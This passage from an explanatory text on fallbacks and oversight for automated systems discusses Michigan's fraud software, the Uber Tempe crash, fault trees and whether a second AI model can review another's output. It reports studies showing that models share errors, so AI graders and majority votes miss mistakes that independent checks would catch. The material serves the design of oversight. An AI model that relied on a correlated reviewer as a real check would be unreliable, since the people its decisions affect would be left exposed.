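The cases also differ in what people can reverse. OpenAI could restore its old model and Michigan could refund money, but neither could undo everything people had done or lost in the meantime. An error that nobody can reverse needs a check before the decision, even if the check is slow.

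Stopping is safe for a train in a station, but not always for a robotaxi or a benefits system. A helicopter can hover or land, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air. Hobbs and colleagues describe a different safe state for a fixed-wing aircraft, which is to keep flying in a circle where it won't hit anything.

### Failures that are not on the list

An owner can't prepare a specific fallback for a kind of failure that nobody has thought of. But two fallbacks in the table, OpenAI's return to the old model and manual entry of flight data at NATS, worked against kinds of failure that nobody had expected, because they dealt with the effect of the failure, whatever its cause.

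Slowing down is the simplest measure of this kind. Because stopping distance grows with the square of speed, the car that needs 25 metres to stop at 20 metres a second needs about 6 at half that speed. NATS similarly cut traffic to what its staff could handle by hand.

Limiting the scale of an action can prevent even more harm. If Michigan's software had paused after its first 100 automatic fraud findings until staff had checked them, about 85 people would have received a wrong finding instead of about 34,000. The pause would have delayed some correct findings by a week or two. Designers can also stop a failure from spreading between parts of a system. *Planning for Mistakes* mentions a US Navy ship where a data entry caused a division by zero in a database program. The error spread to a central control component, and the ship needed a three-hour restart.

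Reverting to an earlier state is possible only if someone has kept the old version and a record of what the new one changed. Calling a person is the most flexible fallback because a person can improvise, but a call centre staffed for ordinary days may be far too small for a crisis.

All these measures need a trigger. When a failure looks like good news, as Michigan's rising penalty income did, the trigger may have to come from random audits.

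### Fallbacks that cause failures

Each fallback is another part that can fail or act at the wrong time. In March 2018 one of Uber's driverless test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, describes how the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her. It identified an emergency with 1.2 seconds left, and then a built-in one-second delay blocked any emergency action. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. The last fallback was the operator in the driver's seat, whose phone was streaming a television programme. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. Police calculated that Herzberg would have cleared the car if she had had time to walk another 2.1 feet.

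Uber added the delay to check for false alarms and reduce extreme braking. The reason was sound, since a needless emergency stop can itself cause a crash. Suppose that a car meets *e* emergencies in a million kilometres and the fallback prevents a crash in a share *s* of them. Suppose also that it brakes needlessly *f* times, and that a share *c* of those stops cause a crash. If all the crashes are equally bad, the fallback helps only if

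*es* > *fc*

A fallback might prevent 80 per cent of the crashes that emergencies would otherwise cause, but also make ten needless stops, one in 50 of which leads to a crash. With one emergency, it prevents 0.8 crashes and causes 0.2. If better software reduces the emergencies to 0.2 but the needless stops stay at ten, the fallback prevents 0.16 crashes and still causes 0.2. It has become harmful because the system around it has improved, as can happen with a reviewer whose skill stays the same. Engineers then have to make the fallback more selective or replace the full stop with a gentler response.

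A manual override can be the weakest part of a design. Engineers can check for this with a *fault tree*, which starts from an accident and works backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. In *Planning for Mistakes*, a train door traps a passenger if the camera and the pressure sensor both fail, or if an operator overrides both. Suppose that when a passenger is in the doorway, the camera fails once in 10,000 times and the sensor, independently, once in 1,000. Both fail together once in 10 million times. If operators wrongly use the override once in 100,000 times, the override is 100 times as likely to trap the passenger as an equipment failure is, so the designers should restrict it before buying a better camera.

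The objection is strongest against fallbacks that act often or interrupt a system that is usually right, and weak against a mechanical key, which does almost no harm while locked in a cupboard.

### Whether the second look must be human

A second AI model can review cases much faster than people can. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) collected 11,055 written answers from 15 models. Grading them at five minutes each would take a lawyer about 920 hours, so the researchers had two AI models grade them all. Human experts scored a sample without knowing which model had written each answer, and they ranked the models in much the same order. This is good evidence that AI graders can compare models, but weaker evidence that they catch the error in a particular answer, as a reviewer must.

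A second model adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. When one model graded others, it overrated those weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one.

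Taking a vote among models doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. In the Colombian study, models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. The vote gave weak models the same weight as strong ones, which partly explains why it did worse than the best one. But the models averaged about 75 per cent, and if their errors had been independent, a majority vote would still have been right about 98 per cent of the time.

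Some of these shared mistakes may come from flawed test questions, which can make every good model look wrong in the same way. Manrique and colleagues found that several of the hardest questions depended on documents the models had not received, and that one contained contradictory figures.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical apart from scale. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If *k* forecasters are equally good and the correlation between their errors is *r*, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error (its average squared size, if the forecasts are unbiased) by

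(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

This is 0.85 for the three models, a reduction of only 15 per cent, and 0.47 for three people with a correlation of 0.2, a reduction of more than half. But the overlap varies with the task. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave models 500 calculation problems and reports correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between their results.

An owner can choose a second model that differs more from the first. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how different 38 models were by compressing their answers together, since texts with shared patterns compress into less space. They then measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answer on ten other tests, beyond what chance would explain. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, the score fell from 0.167 for the most similar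 pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. Choosing a dissimilar reviewer may therefore remove about half of the shared errors that exceed chance, but the study shows an association and did not test models as reviewers.

Even a reviewer with many of the same weaknesses can save people a lot of work. Suppose two models each answer the same 10,000 questions and get 1,000 wrong. When the first is wrong, the second is also wrong 40 per cent of the time (an invented figure), and in 60 per cent of those cases it gives the same wrong answer, as in Kim and colleagues' data. If people read only the questions on which the models disagree, they have 1,360 to read instead of 10,000 and get a chance to correct 760 of the first model's errors. The other 240 go unnoticed, compared with about 33 if the models' errors were independent.

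Catching the remaining failures requires a second check that uses different evidence, which a person or an automated system can supply. The pressure sensor in the train door, for example, detects a passenger whom the camera has missed. In Michigan, another model applying the averaging rule to the same wage records would have produced the same false accusation against the roofer. An automatic request for payslips could have exposed the mistake, but someone with authority over the agency's rules would still have had to read the results and end the averaging.
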